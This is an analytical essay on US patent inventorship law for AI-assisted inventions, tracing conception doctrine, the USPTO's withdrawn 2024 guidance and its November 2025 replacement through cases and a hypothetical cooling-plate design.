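Inventors have long relied on other people's knowledge. Samuel Morse consulted scientists while developing the telegraph, and in *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853) the Supreme Court held that this did not impair his rights as an inventor. In *Shatterproof Glass v. Libbey-Owens Ford* (1985), the Federal Circuit repeated an older statement that inventors may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others". The USPTO cites both cases in its guidance on AI.

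*Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems* (1997) shows that a person can be very helpful in developing an invention without becoming an inventor. Two doctors were developing a catheter with a balloon that opens blocked arteries, and needed a material for the balloon. Hess, an engineer at a company that made plastic tubing, suggested one of its products and showed them how to form it into a balloon. The Federal Circuit held that he was not a joint inventor because what he explained about the material was already known. It compared him to a skilled salesman telling a customer how to use a product.

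*In re VerHoef* (2018) shows that, despite these cases, inventors cannot adopt every idea that someone gives them. Jeff VerHoef was building a harness to help his dog walk after surgery, and had realized that it should connect to the dog's toes. A veterinarian, Alycia Lamb, suggested a figure-eight strap that would loop around the toes and the lower leg. The suggestion worked, and VerHoef applied for a patent as the sole inventor, with a claim that required the figure-eight loop. He argued that he had remained in control of the project and that Lamb had given him the idea freely. The Federal Circuit upheld the USPTO's rejection because VerHoef had admitted that the loop was an essential feature and that it was Lamb's idea, so he had not invented the claimed harness alone.

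Hess told the doctors about an existing material, while Lamb came up with a specific part of the solution that became a limitation of the claim. The reference to "ideas" in *Shatterproof Glass* is therefore too broad if taken literally. An inventor can freely use general knowledge from others, but someone who supplies an important and original feature of the claimed invention is likely to be an inventor too.

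Courts usually decide whether a person is a joint inventor with the three Pannu factors, named after *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about an artificial lens for the eye. According to the USPTO, each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention;
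3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

A person must satisfy all three factors, and Hess failed the third. The words "or reduction to practice" in the first factor are confusing, because Mitsuya contributed a great deal to reducing AZT to practice and was still not an inventor. The Federal Circuit said in the AZT case that each joint inventor must help to arrive at the definite and permanent idea. It is therefore risky to read the first factor to mean that successful testing is enough by itself.

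The threshold is otherwise low. Under section 116 of the patent statute, joint inventors need not work in the same place or at the same time, contribute equally, or contribute to every claim. A sufficient contribution to one claim makes someone a joint inventor, which is why Choi qualified despite his limited part in the trocar patent.

Joint inventors are easy to overlook. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2026), the owner of Fortress, a railing company, had the idea of selling cable railings as ready-made panels, and an employee sketched a design. The cables in the prototype rotated when workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control company suggested changes to fix this, which went into the final design. Fortress named only its owner and its own employee as inventors on two patents. It later agreed that the other two men were joint inventors, but it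 could find only one of them. The Federal Circuit held that Fortress could not correct the patents without notifying the missing man, and that the patents were invalid without his name.

### The engineer in version A

In version A of the cooling-plate example, the AI system only checked the engineer's own design. The engineer had all the limitations of claim 1 in mind before running the check, and completed the conception of claim 2 by choosing the coating. The sketch and the ratio are a particular solution to the problem of cooling the battery, and a competent manufacturer could presumably make the plate from them. The engineer is therefore the sole inventor of both claims.

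The AI system's check, like the NIH test on AZT, confirmed that a finished idea would work. It therefore does not matter whether the engineer was confident beforehand or could have done the simulation's calculations. The company does not have to build a plate, because filing a full description counts as a constructive reduction to practice.

If the check had shown that the coolant would stagnate, and the engineer had then worked out a new ratio, the conception of claim 1 would date from the new ratio, and the engineer would still be the sole inventor. The analysis would be harder if claim 1 covered any plate that keeps all the cells within two degrees of each other. The engineer would then need to have had in mind a way of achieving that result, as in the CRISPR dispute, and one promising sketch might not be enough.

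Who supplies the correction also matters. Suppose a human specialist ran the simulation and proposed the ratio that ended up in claim 1. If the ratio was important and not just a textbook value, the specialist would be in much the same position as Lamb, and would be a joint inventor of claim 1 and of claim 2, which depends on it. If the AI system proposed the ratio instead, the company would have no second inventor to name, and the patent would depend on whether the engineer could be said to have conceived the ratio too.

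## How does the US Patent Office apply the test when AI was used?

If an engineer draws the branching channels of the cooling plate and an AI system supplies the ratio, the engineer has contributed something important to claim 1 but has not thought of all of it. In February 2024, the USPTO issued guidance telling examiners to ask, in such cases, whether the human had contributed enough to the claim. In November 2025, it withdrew that guidance and told them to ask whether the human had conceived the claim, as they would for any other invention.

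This may turn out to be a looser test, though it sounds like a return to a stricter one, because the USPTO also dropped most of its guidance on which human contributions are too small.

### Borrowing a test for joint inventors

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the USPTO 120 days to explain how inventorship works when inventors use AI. The USPTO responded with its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), which covered all applications and patents regardless of filing date and has since been withdrawn.

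The office borrowed the Pannu factors, which courts use to decide whether a person contributed enough to count as a joint inventor. It acknowledged that these factors generally apply to two or more people, but wrote "it follows" that one person working with an AI system must also make a significant contribution.

Applying the test for joint inventors to one person using an AI system is not an obvious step. Joint inventors can each contribute only part of an invention because the others account for the rest, but a person working only with AI has no other inventor to do that. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, describes the 2024 approach as treating AI as "an unnamed joint inventor". That seems right, since the human had to contribute a joint inventor's share and the AI could do the rest.

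A lone human had to contribute significantly to every claim, whereas an ordinary joint inventor needs to contribute to only one. At least one named inventor also had to recognize and appreciate the invention. If no human had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to cancel or amend it. The USPTO conceded that there was "no bright-line test" for significance, and offered five principles to help:

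1. Using an AI system does not stop a person from being an inventor.
2. Recognizing a problem or having a general goal is not conception, so someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor. However, a person could contribute significantly by constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem.
3. Reducing an invention to practice is not enough by itself. Someone who merely recognizes and appreciates an AI system's output as an invention is "not necessarily an inventor", particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to people of ordinary skill. Someone who adds significantly to the output may be one, and sometimes a successful experiment with it will do.
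4. A person who develops an "essential building block" of an invention may be an inventor without taking part in every later step. This can include designing, building or training an AI system for a specific problem.
5. Owning or overseeing an AI system does not make someone the inventor of what it produces.

The building-block principle comes from *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute v. Ono Pharmaceutical* (2020). Two scientists had discovered that human tumors carry a protein, PD-L1, that inhibits the immune response by interacting with another protein, PD-1. The Federal Circuit held that they were joint inventors of the claimed invention, treating tumors with antibodies against PD-1, even though they had not conceived it. Other people completed the idea in that case, but the USPTO extended the principle to cases in which an AI system does.

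### The toy car and the cancer drug

The USPTO published two worked examples with the 2024 guidance. One is about a transaxle, a unit that combines a vehicle's gearbox and drive axle. Kim, Kumar and Sked (2024) go through three of the transaxle scenarios in a set of USPTO slides, *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*.

Ruth and Morgan, engineers at a toy company, ask an AI system to "create an original design for a transaxle for a model car". They review its design and agree that it should work. They are not inventors of the transaxle, because their prompt only restated the problem and recognizing that the design should work did not contribute to its conception. Morgan then builds the transaxle from steel, following the design exactly. A claim to the steel version has no human inventor either, because steel is a common material for the purpose.

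Next, the engineers ask for alternatives, and the AI system suggests a casing that splits along a horizontal plane instead of a vertical one. They experiment with this and arrive at a new design with an elongated casing and its parts in specific positions. Morgan also designs a clip to hold the transmission in place. This time the engineers are inventors. The claim still requires the horizontal split, which the AI system suggested, but under the 2024 test this did not disqualify them because their own additions were significant.

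The patent blog IPKat, in *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor...* (2024), describes the two remaining scenarios. In one, the AI system suggests a conventional material for the new transaxle, and Ruth and Morgan are still the inventors of a dependent claim that requires that material. In the other, the engineer who oversaw the AI system's creation and training is not an inventor because the engineer knew nothing about the transaxle problem.

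In the USPTO's *Example 2*, Marisa, a professor, wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated receptor protein but not the normal version. An AI model scores about 20,000 compounds from existing datasets, and she picks the top six. Her postdoc, Naz, makes and tests them. The most promising one also binds to the normal receptor, which would cause side effects, so Marisa and Naz modify its structure. They are joint inventors of the modified compound. Raghu, who ran the model, is not an inventor because preparing its inputs and sorting its results took only ordinary skill. Lauren, who had trained the model for general use, is not an inventor either.

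In an alternative scenario, Raghu builds a new AI system that redesigns compounds for this type of therapy. Marisa chooses five properties that a successful drug needs, related to factors such as absorption and toxicity, and defines a mathematical function that scores compounds on all five. The system searches for high-scoring structures and outputs six new compounds. Marisa makes and tests them, and one is the best candidate. The USPTO considered Raghu and Marisa the inventors of that compound, although the AI system had worked out its structure, because they had built the system for this specific problem and Marisa had recognized that the result could be a drug.

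This result is generous, because under the gene cases nobody can conceive a chemical substance without knowing its structure, and here both humans learned the structure from a machine. By the reasoning behind this result, an engineer who built an AI system specifically to design cooling plates might have been the inventor of a plate that the system designed.

### Back to ordinary conception

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO, led by John Squires, who became director under President Trump, rescinded the 2024 guidance "in its entirety". The USPTO reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several natural persons are joint inventors, and an AI system is not a person. When one human works with AI, there is therefore "no joint inventorship question to analyze". This is a fair criticism of the 2024 reasoning. The change also had a political reason, which the USPTO gave in its announcement.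 It was implementing a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to revise the previous administration's policies to promote American leadership in AI.

When only one person worked with AI, examiners must now apply the conception test from the AZT case unmodified, so that person must have known every limitation of the claim. The USPTO adds that people who cannot describe an invention with particularity cannot later prove that they had a complete mental picture of it. If several people worked with AI, the Pannu factors still determine which of them are joint inventors.

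The office says AI systems may "provide services and generate ideas" while remaining tools of the human who conceived the invention. In 2024, it recognized that an AI system might perform acts that would count as inventing if a human performed them. It left this out in 2025 and offered no new worked examples.

### Is the 2025 rule looser or tighter?

Read literally, the 2025 rule is stricter. The engineer who drew the channels but got the ratio from an AI system would probably have passed in 2024, because the channels are a significant part of claim 1. Under the 2025 rule, the engineer must also have known the ratio.

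The transaxle with the clip raises the same problem. The Pannu factors still apply to Ruth and Morgan because they are two people. But joint inventors must together have conceived the whole claim, and neither Ruth nor Morgan thought of the horizontal split.

An engineer who reads the AI system's ratio then knows it, but the USPTO does not say whether the knowledge must originate with the engineer. On a strict reading, the human must have come up with every limitation, or at least every one that was not already common knowledge. On a lenient reading, the human only has to understand them all by the time of filing. The lenient reading would make the 2025 rule much looser than the old one, because anyone who studied a finished AI design carefully enough would count as having conceived it.

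In 2024, the USPTO warned that someone who merely recognizes and appreciates an AI system's output is not necessarily an inventor, which largely ruled out claiming inventorship on that basis. The 2025 guidance omits this warning and the statements about people who only pose a problem or only own the system, although the general rule that a goal is not a conception still applies.

The phrase "generate ideas" gives the lenient reading some support, because it would add little if a human lost the patent whenever one of those ideas ended up in a claim. The office also justifies the phrase by citing cases that let inventors use other people's ideas. But the sentence describes tools used by a human "who conceived the claimed invention", so it assumes conception without explaining what counts as conception.

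The precedents favor the strict reading. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO based its warning on *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), in which the Federal Circuit found that taking another's invention and appreciating it was not conception. A court could decide that this applies only when the other inventor is human, but the case is still good law even though the USPTO has withdrawn the guidance that cited it.

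The rule for plant patents, which cover new plant varieties, also suggests that appreciating an invention is not enough to make someone its inventor. Someone who appreciates that a plant is unique and reproduces it asexually (from a cutting, for example) must also have contributed to creating it. The USPTO repeated this rule in 2025 and said that it holds for plants invented with AI. It is more likely that the office considers appreciation insufficient for all inventions than that it deliberately left machines and drugs out of the rule, because the plant rule comes from existing case law and the office says it applies one standard to all inventions.

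The patent attorneys Rich and Borella (2025) expect challengers in court to take the strict view, and warn that inventors who used AI may need to show that they conceived "each and every claim element themselves". In practice, the USPTO may apply the lenient reading while courts apply the strict one.

### Version C under both sets of guidance

In version C of the cooling-plate example, the engineer stated only a goal, chose one of the AI system's three designs and could explain the choice. The coating in claim 2 was the engineer's own.

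Claim 1 probably fails under the 2024 guidance. The engineer in version C stated the goal, which was not enough, and chose a design, which looks like recognizing a good output. The engineer did a little more than Ruth and Morgan, who had only one design to approve. In the cancer example, the USPTO listed Marisa's choice of six compounds among her contributions, but it relied mainly on the work she and Naz did afterwards. The engineer did no such work on the channels or the ratio.

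Whether the engineer invented claim 2 depends on the coating. If the coating is a standard material for such plates, it is like the steel in the transaxle, and the claim fails. If it is original and important to the plate, it is more like Morgan's clip, and the engineer is the inventor of claim 2 even though the AI system designed everything else. The company could then have saved its application by canceling claim 1, but a rival could have avoided the resulting narrower patent by using a different coating.

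Under the 2025 guidance, the coating makes no difference. If it is enough to understand the design the AI system produced, the engineer conceived both claims. If the engineer had to come up with the design, both claims fail, because claim 2 includes the channels and the ratio from claim 1.

| | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance, lenient reading | 2025 guidance, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Probably fails | Passes | Fails |
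| Claim 2, standard coating | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Claim 2, original and important coating | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### What the examiner sees

An examiner would seldom apply any of these tests, because the USPTO generally presumes that the named inventors are the right ones. If the company names the engineer and describes only the plate, the application gives the examiner no reason to ask about AI.

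The USPTO kept the same presumption in 2024 but added reminders. It told examiners to weigh any evidence about inventorship carefully and said they could ask applicants for information if they had a reasonable basis for doubt. Applicants had a duty to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. Patent attorneys might need to ask their clients whether and how they had used AI. The USPTO still expected that applicants would rarely have to submit anything about inventorship.

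The 2025 guidance contains none of these reminders, but the underlying duties presumably still apply because the office did not amend the regulations that impose them. According to Mondaq's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance With New Guidance*, however, examiners should not apply special scrutiny merely because an inventor used AI. The article also advises people who draft applications to avoid describing AI as the "decision-maker". Such wording can make an examiner less likely to ask who conceived the invention, though it does not change who did.

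Under its 2025 guidance, the USPTO tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that names an AI system as an inventor, even if the application also names a human. A company that listed its AI agent alongside its engineer would therefore have all its claims rejected until it corrected the list. If the company listed only the engineer, the examiner would probably not raise inventorship.

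A granted patent is therefore weak evidence that a human conceived the invention. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that uncertainty about attribution is a distinct risk that valuations of AI-assisted inventions should account for.

### Ornamental designs and foreign applications

The same inventorship standard applies to design patents, so a company that wants to patent the look of an AI-generated bottle also needs a human inventor.

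Applicants who file abroad first can often claim "priority" from the foreign application, which means the USPTO treats the invention as if they had filed on the earlier date. This can protect them against anything others published in between. But the two applications must have at least one human inventor in common. If the foreign application names a human and an AI system, the applicant can list only the human in the United States. If it names only an AI system, as Thaler's applications did, the USPTO will not accept the priority claim. The 2024 guidance had the same rule.

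### How lawyers received the change

Lawyers differ on how much the November 2025 guidance changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it "a significant policy shift". Rich and Borella say the case law is the same but has a new "point of emphasis", as when a sports league tells referees to enforce an existing rule differently. They think the new administration wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. These accounts are compatible, since the Patent Office can change how it examines applications without a change in the law.

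Foley & Lardner expects the new guidance to simplify the analysis, and it does remove the question of how significant a contribution must be. But applicants have lost the worked examples, which showed where the office drew the line. In a comment on IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal's Approach*, Steve Capella hoped that the office would supply new ones. An anonymous commenter there doubted that a human who merely reads an AI system's invention is an actual inventor, and suggested that the office might instead treat that person as someone who "discovers" it, a word that also appears in the statute.

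Summerfield and Valente (2024), in *New U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Inventions*, complained that the 2024 guidance offered little certainty beyond what recent precedent already provided. After public feedback, the office published answers to common questions. In *New FAQs available on Inventorship Guidance for AI-assisted Inventions*, it denied having created a heightened standard for people who use AI.

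IPKat was more satisfied with the position, calling it "reassuring" and predicting that any valuable AI-assisted invention would involve a significant human contribution. It argued that the most capable AI systems needed either creative prompting or people to design them for a particular problem. That judgment was about the systems of July 2024 and does not cover version D, where an agent picks the problem and designs the plate.

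### What the guidance binds

Neither set of guidance binds a court. The USPTO stated in 2024 that its guidance did not have "the force and effect of law", and that rejections would still rest on the statute and case law, which applicants could argue about on appeal. The 2025 document is also guidance for examiners. A judge who hears a dispute over the cooling plate will interpret the Patent Act and the Federal Circuit's precedents, whichever guidance was in force when the examiner approved the patent. Shchetynin and colleagues note that there is little case law on how much a human must contribute when AI does part of the inventing.

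The 2025 guidance was still current in April 2026, according to the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page, which archives the 2024 guidance and its two examples as "not current". The page also lists a December 2025 notice of a coming change to the examiners' manual, but that change concerns which subject matter is eligible for a patent, not who invented it.

As of July 2026, the latest revision of the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2024) was from November 2024, and it reflects neither document. When the USPTO (2024) published the revised sections, it explained that they reflect only guidance in effect by January 31, 2024. The office issued its first guidance on AI-assisted inventions two weeks after that date.

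## Where does the conception test fail when AI works with little human direction?

The precedents on conception concern people who had help from other people or from laboratory equipment, so a court deciding who invented the cooling plate would have to extend those precedents. In version A, the engineer had the whole design in mind before the AI system ran, but in the other versions the channels and the ratio came from the AI system.

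An engineer who wants to count as the inventor of claim 1 could argue that the prompt was precise enough, that choosing the design took judgment, or that understanding the finished design is sufficient. Each argument has some merit, but accepting the last would make almost any AI-generated design patentable.

### A precise prompt

The engineer in version B drew no channels but wrote constraints so tight that few plates could satisfy them. This engineer's best argument comes from the AZT case, in which the Federal Circuit treated an idea as complete once a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. If the constraints leave almost no freedom, finding a plate that meets them is only a calculation, and inventors have long left calculations to assistants and computers. The USPTO's withdrawn 2024 guidance accepted a similar argument for carefully constructed prompts.

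However, a description can identify exactly one thing without telling anyone what it is. "The ten-billionth prime number" picks out a single number, but almost nobody who uses the phrase has that number in mind. Likewise, the engineer's constraints might completely determine the ratio without the engineer being able to say what it is. Limits on thickness, pressure and temperature describe what the plate must achieve, whereas claim 1 describes how its channels are laid out. In the gene cases, knowing what a gene did and having a strategy for finding it did not amount to conceiving it.

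IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* treats prompts the same way. Its example is a request to "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation", which resembles the problem in the railing case. Such a prompt contains a research goal but no solution, even if a company can date it precisely and tie it to a named engineer.

This objection is convincing for version B, but a more specific prompt could change the result. If the engineer had asked for branching channels that narrow at each branching by a ratio between 0.7 and 0.9, and told the AI system to find the best value, the engineer would have thought of both the branching and the narrowing. The engineer could then probably claim a plate with any ratio in that range. A claim to a ratio of exactly 0.8 would be harder to support, because a court might see the search for the best value as routine testing of a finished idea,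 or it might see the value as part of the idea. As a rough guide, the engineer's position improves as more of the claim's limitations appear in the prompt.

People already design things this way. Shchetynin and colleagues cite a 2022 US patent on an AI system for designing manufactured parts, in which the user enters a desired part, some objectives, a weight for each objective and limits on similarity. They also cite a patent application for a system that generates drug molecules after the user gives it examples of desirable and undesirable ones. A user could give either system a great deal of information without stating the structure it returns.

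### Choosing among designs

In version C, the engineer asked for a plate that keeps the cells evenly cool, received three designs and picked one for reasons they can explain. According to IPWatchdog, an engineer who can give good reasons for accepting one design and rejecting the rest has effectively described the invention as precisely as the law requires. Choosing can also be the hardest part of the work, because if an AI system returns ten thousand molecules, nobody has a drug until someone works out which one is worth making.

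But being able to describe a design shows only that the engineer has the idea now. All three plates were complete before the engineer opened the file, and choosing one added no limitation to claim 1. If a head of department picks the best of three designs by her staff, she may show excellent judgment, but her staff are the inventors. The USPTO's 2025 guidance implies that people must be able to describe an invention with particularity to prove that they conceived it, but it does not imply that everyone who can describe an invention conceived it.

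A choice counts for more when it changes what the patent claims. If the engineer had taken the channels from one design and the inlet from another, and seen why they would work well together, the combination would be the engineer's own idea. But a claim to that combination would still include channels the AI system had designed, so the engineer would have conceived only part of the combination.

Evidence of a reasoned choice also tends to disappear because, as IPWatchdog points out, organizations keep the design they used and throw away the alternatives. The two rejected plates, with a note on why the engineer rejected them, would be better evidence of the engineer's judgment than the plate in the application.

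### Understanding a finished design

It can be argued that understanding is enough, because an engineer who has studied the plate until every limitation is clear now has a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. The gene cases also give this some support. Courts dated conception from when the researchers learned the sequence, even though they had, in effect, read it off laboratory equipment. If an AI system is also equipment, as the USPTO says, and may "generate ideas", the engineer seems to be in the same position. The public would lose nothing, since the application would teach it just as much about the plate.

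The argument against treating understanding as conception is that reading a colleague's design does not make anyone its inventor. VerHoef understood the veterinarian's figure-eight loop and used it on his own dog, but the loop was still her idea. The researchers in the gene cases did more than read a result, because they planned and ran the work that produced it. If understanding were enough, the inventor of an AI-generated plate would be whoever studied the file first, and two engineers who studied it at the same time might both qualify. An engineer who had only read the design might also hesitate to sign the inventor's declaration, which requires signers to believe they are an "original inventor".

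The best reply from supporters of the lenient reading is that the rule about colleagues exists to protect colleagues, and an AI system has no reputation or income to protect. That may be right as policy, but it does not describe current law very well. Courts require patents to name the true inventors whether or not anyone feels cheated. In the railing case, the patents failed without the missing inventor's name, although he was not asking for credit and the owner could not find him.

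If VerHoef had got the loop from a chatbot instead of a veterinarian, he would have been the sole inventor of the harness on the lenient reading, but the claim would have had no complete set of inventors on the strict reading. No court has had to choose between these results.

### Six cases and 23 opinions

In August 2024, Shchetynin and colleagues at the University of Turin put similar situations to 23 people. Eleven were experienced patent practitioners or professors of patent law, and seven were students of intellectual property. Asked separately, four described themselves as experts in AI. Each respondent read six cases, each with a patent claim and an account of how a researcher and an AI tool had arrived at it. Respondents were to assume that the invention was new and not obvious, and say how far they agreed that the researcher met "the legal criteria" to be named as inventor.

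The cases came in three pairs, and the second case in each pair added some human involvement. The claims for the bicycle and the touchscreen came from real exchanges with ChatGPT. The air disinfection device was a real patented product, but the improvement that the AI tool found by simulation was hypothetical.

| Case | What the researcher did | Inventor | Neutral | Not an inventor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
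| 1. Folding bicycle | Asked for a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 2. Folding bicycle | Also asked for a single frame with a folding fork and folding rear stays | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Air disinfection device | Chose five features of an existing device to vary, and the values to try | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Air disinfection device | Also noticed that one fan did nearly as well as two | 15 | 5 | 3 |
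| 5. Touchscreen gestures | Asked for an improvement on an Apple patent that would not infringe it | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 6. Touchscreen gestures | Also asked for changes that loosened the wording of the claim | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The respondents agreed most about the single vague prompt in case 1, where about 70 percent thought the researcher was not an inventor. They split almost evenly over case 2, even though everyone had read the same few prompts. One patent expert thought the user had supplied the solution and ChatGPT had only added obvious details. Another thought the prompts were slight refinements and ChatGPT had added features nobody had asked for. Extra human involvement did not change the totals for the air disinfection device, although the number who "strongly" considered the researcher an inventor rose from two to five.

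Respondents were most willing to recognize an inventor when the AI tool ran simulations, and several saw it as no different from other software. One expert compared it to a laboratory technician who carries out someone else's experiments. Another wrote that if a lead engineer gave the problem to a research team, everyone would be a co-inventor, and that replacing the team with AI would not change the lead engineer's position.

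Under US law, this comparison helps the researcher less than it seems to. If the team members would have been co-inventors, the lead engineer must have conceived only part of the claim, and once AI replaces the team, nobody has conceived the rest. The claim in case 3 requires a honeycomb-shaped filter and a gap of 4 millimeters. The researcher had listed the honeycomb among the shapes to try, but the simulation picked the gap from a range of 0 to 100 millimeters.

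The survey is a self-described pilot, and its 23 respondents cannot represent the profession. The question also did not specify which country's legal criteria to apply. The survey is still useful evidence that people who know patent law can read a complete record of what the human did and disagree about what it amounts to, a disagreement that better records would not have settled.

### When nobody conceived the claim

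None of the engineer's three arguments works for version D. The AI agent picked the problem, so the engineer wrote no prompt about it, and nobody chose among designs or studied the one the company filed. The engineer's standing instruction expressed a general idea about coated parts and did not describe this plate. The company could not repair the application by having the engineer study the plate after filing, because filing counts as reduction to practice and someone must have conceived the invention by then.

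If the engineer had spent an evening studying the file before the company submitted it, version D would have become another case of understanding a finished design. On the lenient reading of the 2025 guidance, the engineer would then have counted as the inventor. The patent system probably gains little from making ownership of the plate depend on whether the engineer studied the file.

In 2023 the European Patent Office described AI that invents without human direction as science fiction, according to Shchetynin and colleagues. The clearest evidence that AI now needs very little direction to produce original technical work comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so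 OpenAI published results on a little over nine percent of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Mathematics as such is not patentable, so no one needs to find an inventor for these proofs. But a practical application of one might be patentable, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) mentions improvements to important computer algorithms among the results. The release is relevant mainly for what the humans contributed. Giving a model an open problem is like asking for a plate that keeps the cells evenly cool, because both state a goal and leave the whole solution to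 the machine. If the same process had produced the cooling plate, nobody would have conceived claim 1.

The people at OpenAI made choices, such as which problems to attempt and what to publish, but such choices do not supply a solution. They also may not have understood everything they posted. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Leech and colleagues, about 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. Such a proof can establish that a result is correct before any human understands why, so in patent terms it can verify an idea that may not yet be in anyone's mind.

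OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the human role in the rest. Other reports also describe little human direction. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years. According to Scientific American, the model only had to be told not to give up. Such encouragement may well help, but it would not make the person who gave it a joint inventor.

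Laboratory science has also moved toward AI that works with little human direction, with robots doing the physical work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces such systems back to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds in early drug discovery and used the results of each round to choose the next tests. More recent systems connect language models to laboratory equipment and can plan and carry out chemistry tasks.

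King still considers humans better at several things, including identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. This advantage may keep people involved in most projects for some time, so version C may remain more common than version D. But it does not help them qualify as inventors, because identifying an important problem is not conception.

### When nobody can separate the contributions

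It can also be impossible to tell which parts of a result came from a human's thinking, even when the human did a good deal of it. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished answers. OpenAI described the human supervision as limited. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems selected the best of a few attempts. The staff did not keep clear records of these exchanges, according to The Stack. If one of the answers had been a patentable device, it would have been hard to establish whether a suggested strategy contained the crucial idea.

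A more careful company could avoid missing records, but Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that even a perfect log would not always show whether an idea came from the user or the system. By "fluid agency" they mean that a modern AI system takes unpredictable paths through a task, responds to everything earlier in the exchange, and adapts to its user's preferences. The user's thinking also adapts to the system's output. After enough rounds, an idea from the system may extend the user's earlier comments, and an instruction from the user may be a response to something the system proposed. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability" and conclude that the law should stop trying to trace where such ideas came from and treat the person who directed the work as the inventor.

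Suppose the cooling plate came out of three weeks of conversation. The engineer complained that the far end of an early design ran hot, and the AI system suggested narrowing the channels along their length. The engineer said that the airways in a lung narrow as they branch, and the system proposed a branching layout with a ratio of 0.8. The engineer worried that the narrow channels would clog, so the system changed the ratio to 0.85, and that ratio went into claim 1.

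A complete log would settle more of the inventorship question here than Mukherjee and Chang allow, because it would show that the engineer brought up branching and the AI system supplied both ratios. The system might never have arrived at 0.85 without the engineer's remarks, but inventorship in patent law does not usually depend on influences that remote. Human inventors also absorb ideas from colleagues, teachers and textbooks, and courts ask who came up with the particular features in the claim. Someone who only complained about loose cables would not be a joint inventor of the railing's tensioning mechanism.

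Their argument is stronger when no single message contains the idea. The ratio might have changed in small steps over two hundred exchanges, with each step responding to a comment about pressure or cost. Attribution is even harder if five engineers took part, because the system may have been adapting to one person's comments or to all of them, and US law would require the company to decide which of the five were joint inventors. IPWatchdog notes that in a long exchange, the machine has often generated the intermediate record that would normally show who had which idea.

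The US Copyright Office has already faced a mixture of this kind in an image called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The applicant had made it with an AI image generator, and argued that 624 rounds of prompts and his later edits made him its author. Mukherjee and Chang recount that the office refused to register the image because it contained "inextricably merged, inseparable contributions" from human and machine. Uncertainty about who contributed what therefore counted against the applicant. The USPTO instead presumes that the named inventors are the true ones, so in a patent case the same uncertainty would probably help the applicant, at least until someone challenged the patent.

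### When people conceived only part of a claim

A claim can lack enough human conception even when the human and AI contributions are easy to separate. If the engineer thought of the branching channels and the AI system worked out the ratio, then on the strict reading no inventor conceived the ratio.

A human who had supplied the ratio would be a joint inventor, but the company cannot name an AI system as one. The company could delete the ratio from the claim and keep the branching channels, which the engineer did conceive. But an older plate with branching channels might then make the broader claim unpatentable.

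Narrowing a claim usually makes it easier to patent, but here it could have the opposite effect. Suppose the company first claimed any plate with branching channels, and the examiner rejected the claim because a similar plate already existed. The company's attorney would normally add another feature from the application to the claim. Adding the ratio, which the AI system supplied, might make the claim new and nonobvious but also leave it without a human inventor for every feature.

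The gap could also appear after the engineer has finished work. Shchetynin and colleagues note that AI systems already help attorneys draft claims and answer objections from patent offices, and that a suggested amendment could alter the conception of the invention. An amendment has to stay within the original description, which limits this risk. But if an AI system also wrote the description, it may have included variations that no engineer had considered.

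Disqualifying a claim because a machine supplied a small detail would be excessive. Steel was an obvious choice for the toy transaxle, and a human who suggested it would not have become a joint inventor. A court could therefore ask whether a human who made the AI system's contribution would have been a joint inventor. If so, the claim has a serious gap in human conception; otherwise, the humans conceived everything that matters. This test would be workable, but it would bring back the Pannu factors for AI contributions, an approach the USPTO rejected in 2025.

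### When the rule rewards exaggeration

A company with a version D plate does better if it describes the plate as version A. Thaler disclaimed any part in the conception and got no patent. If he had named himself as the inventor and not mentioned DABUS, an examiner would have had little reason to doubt him.

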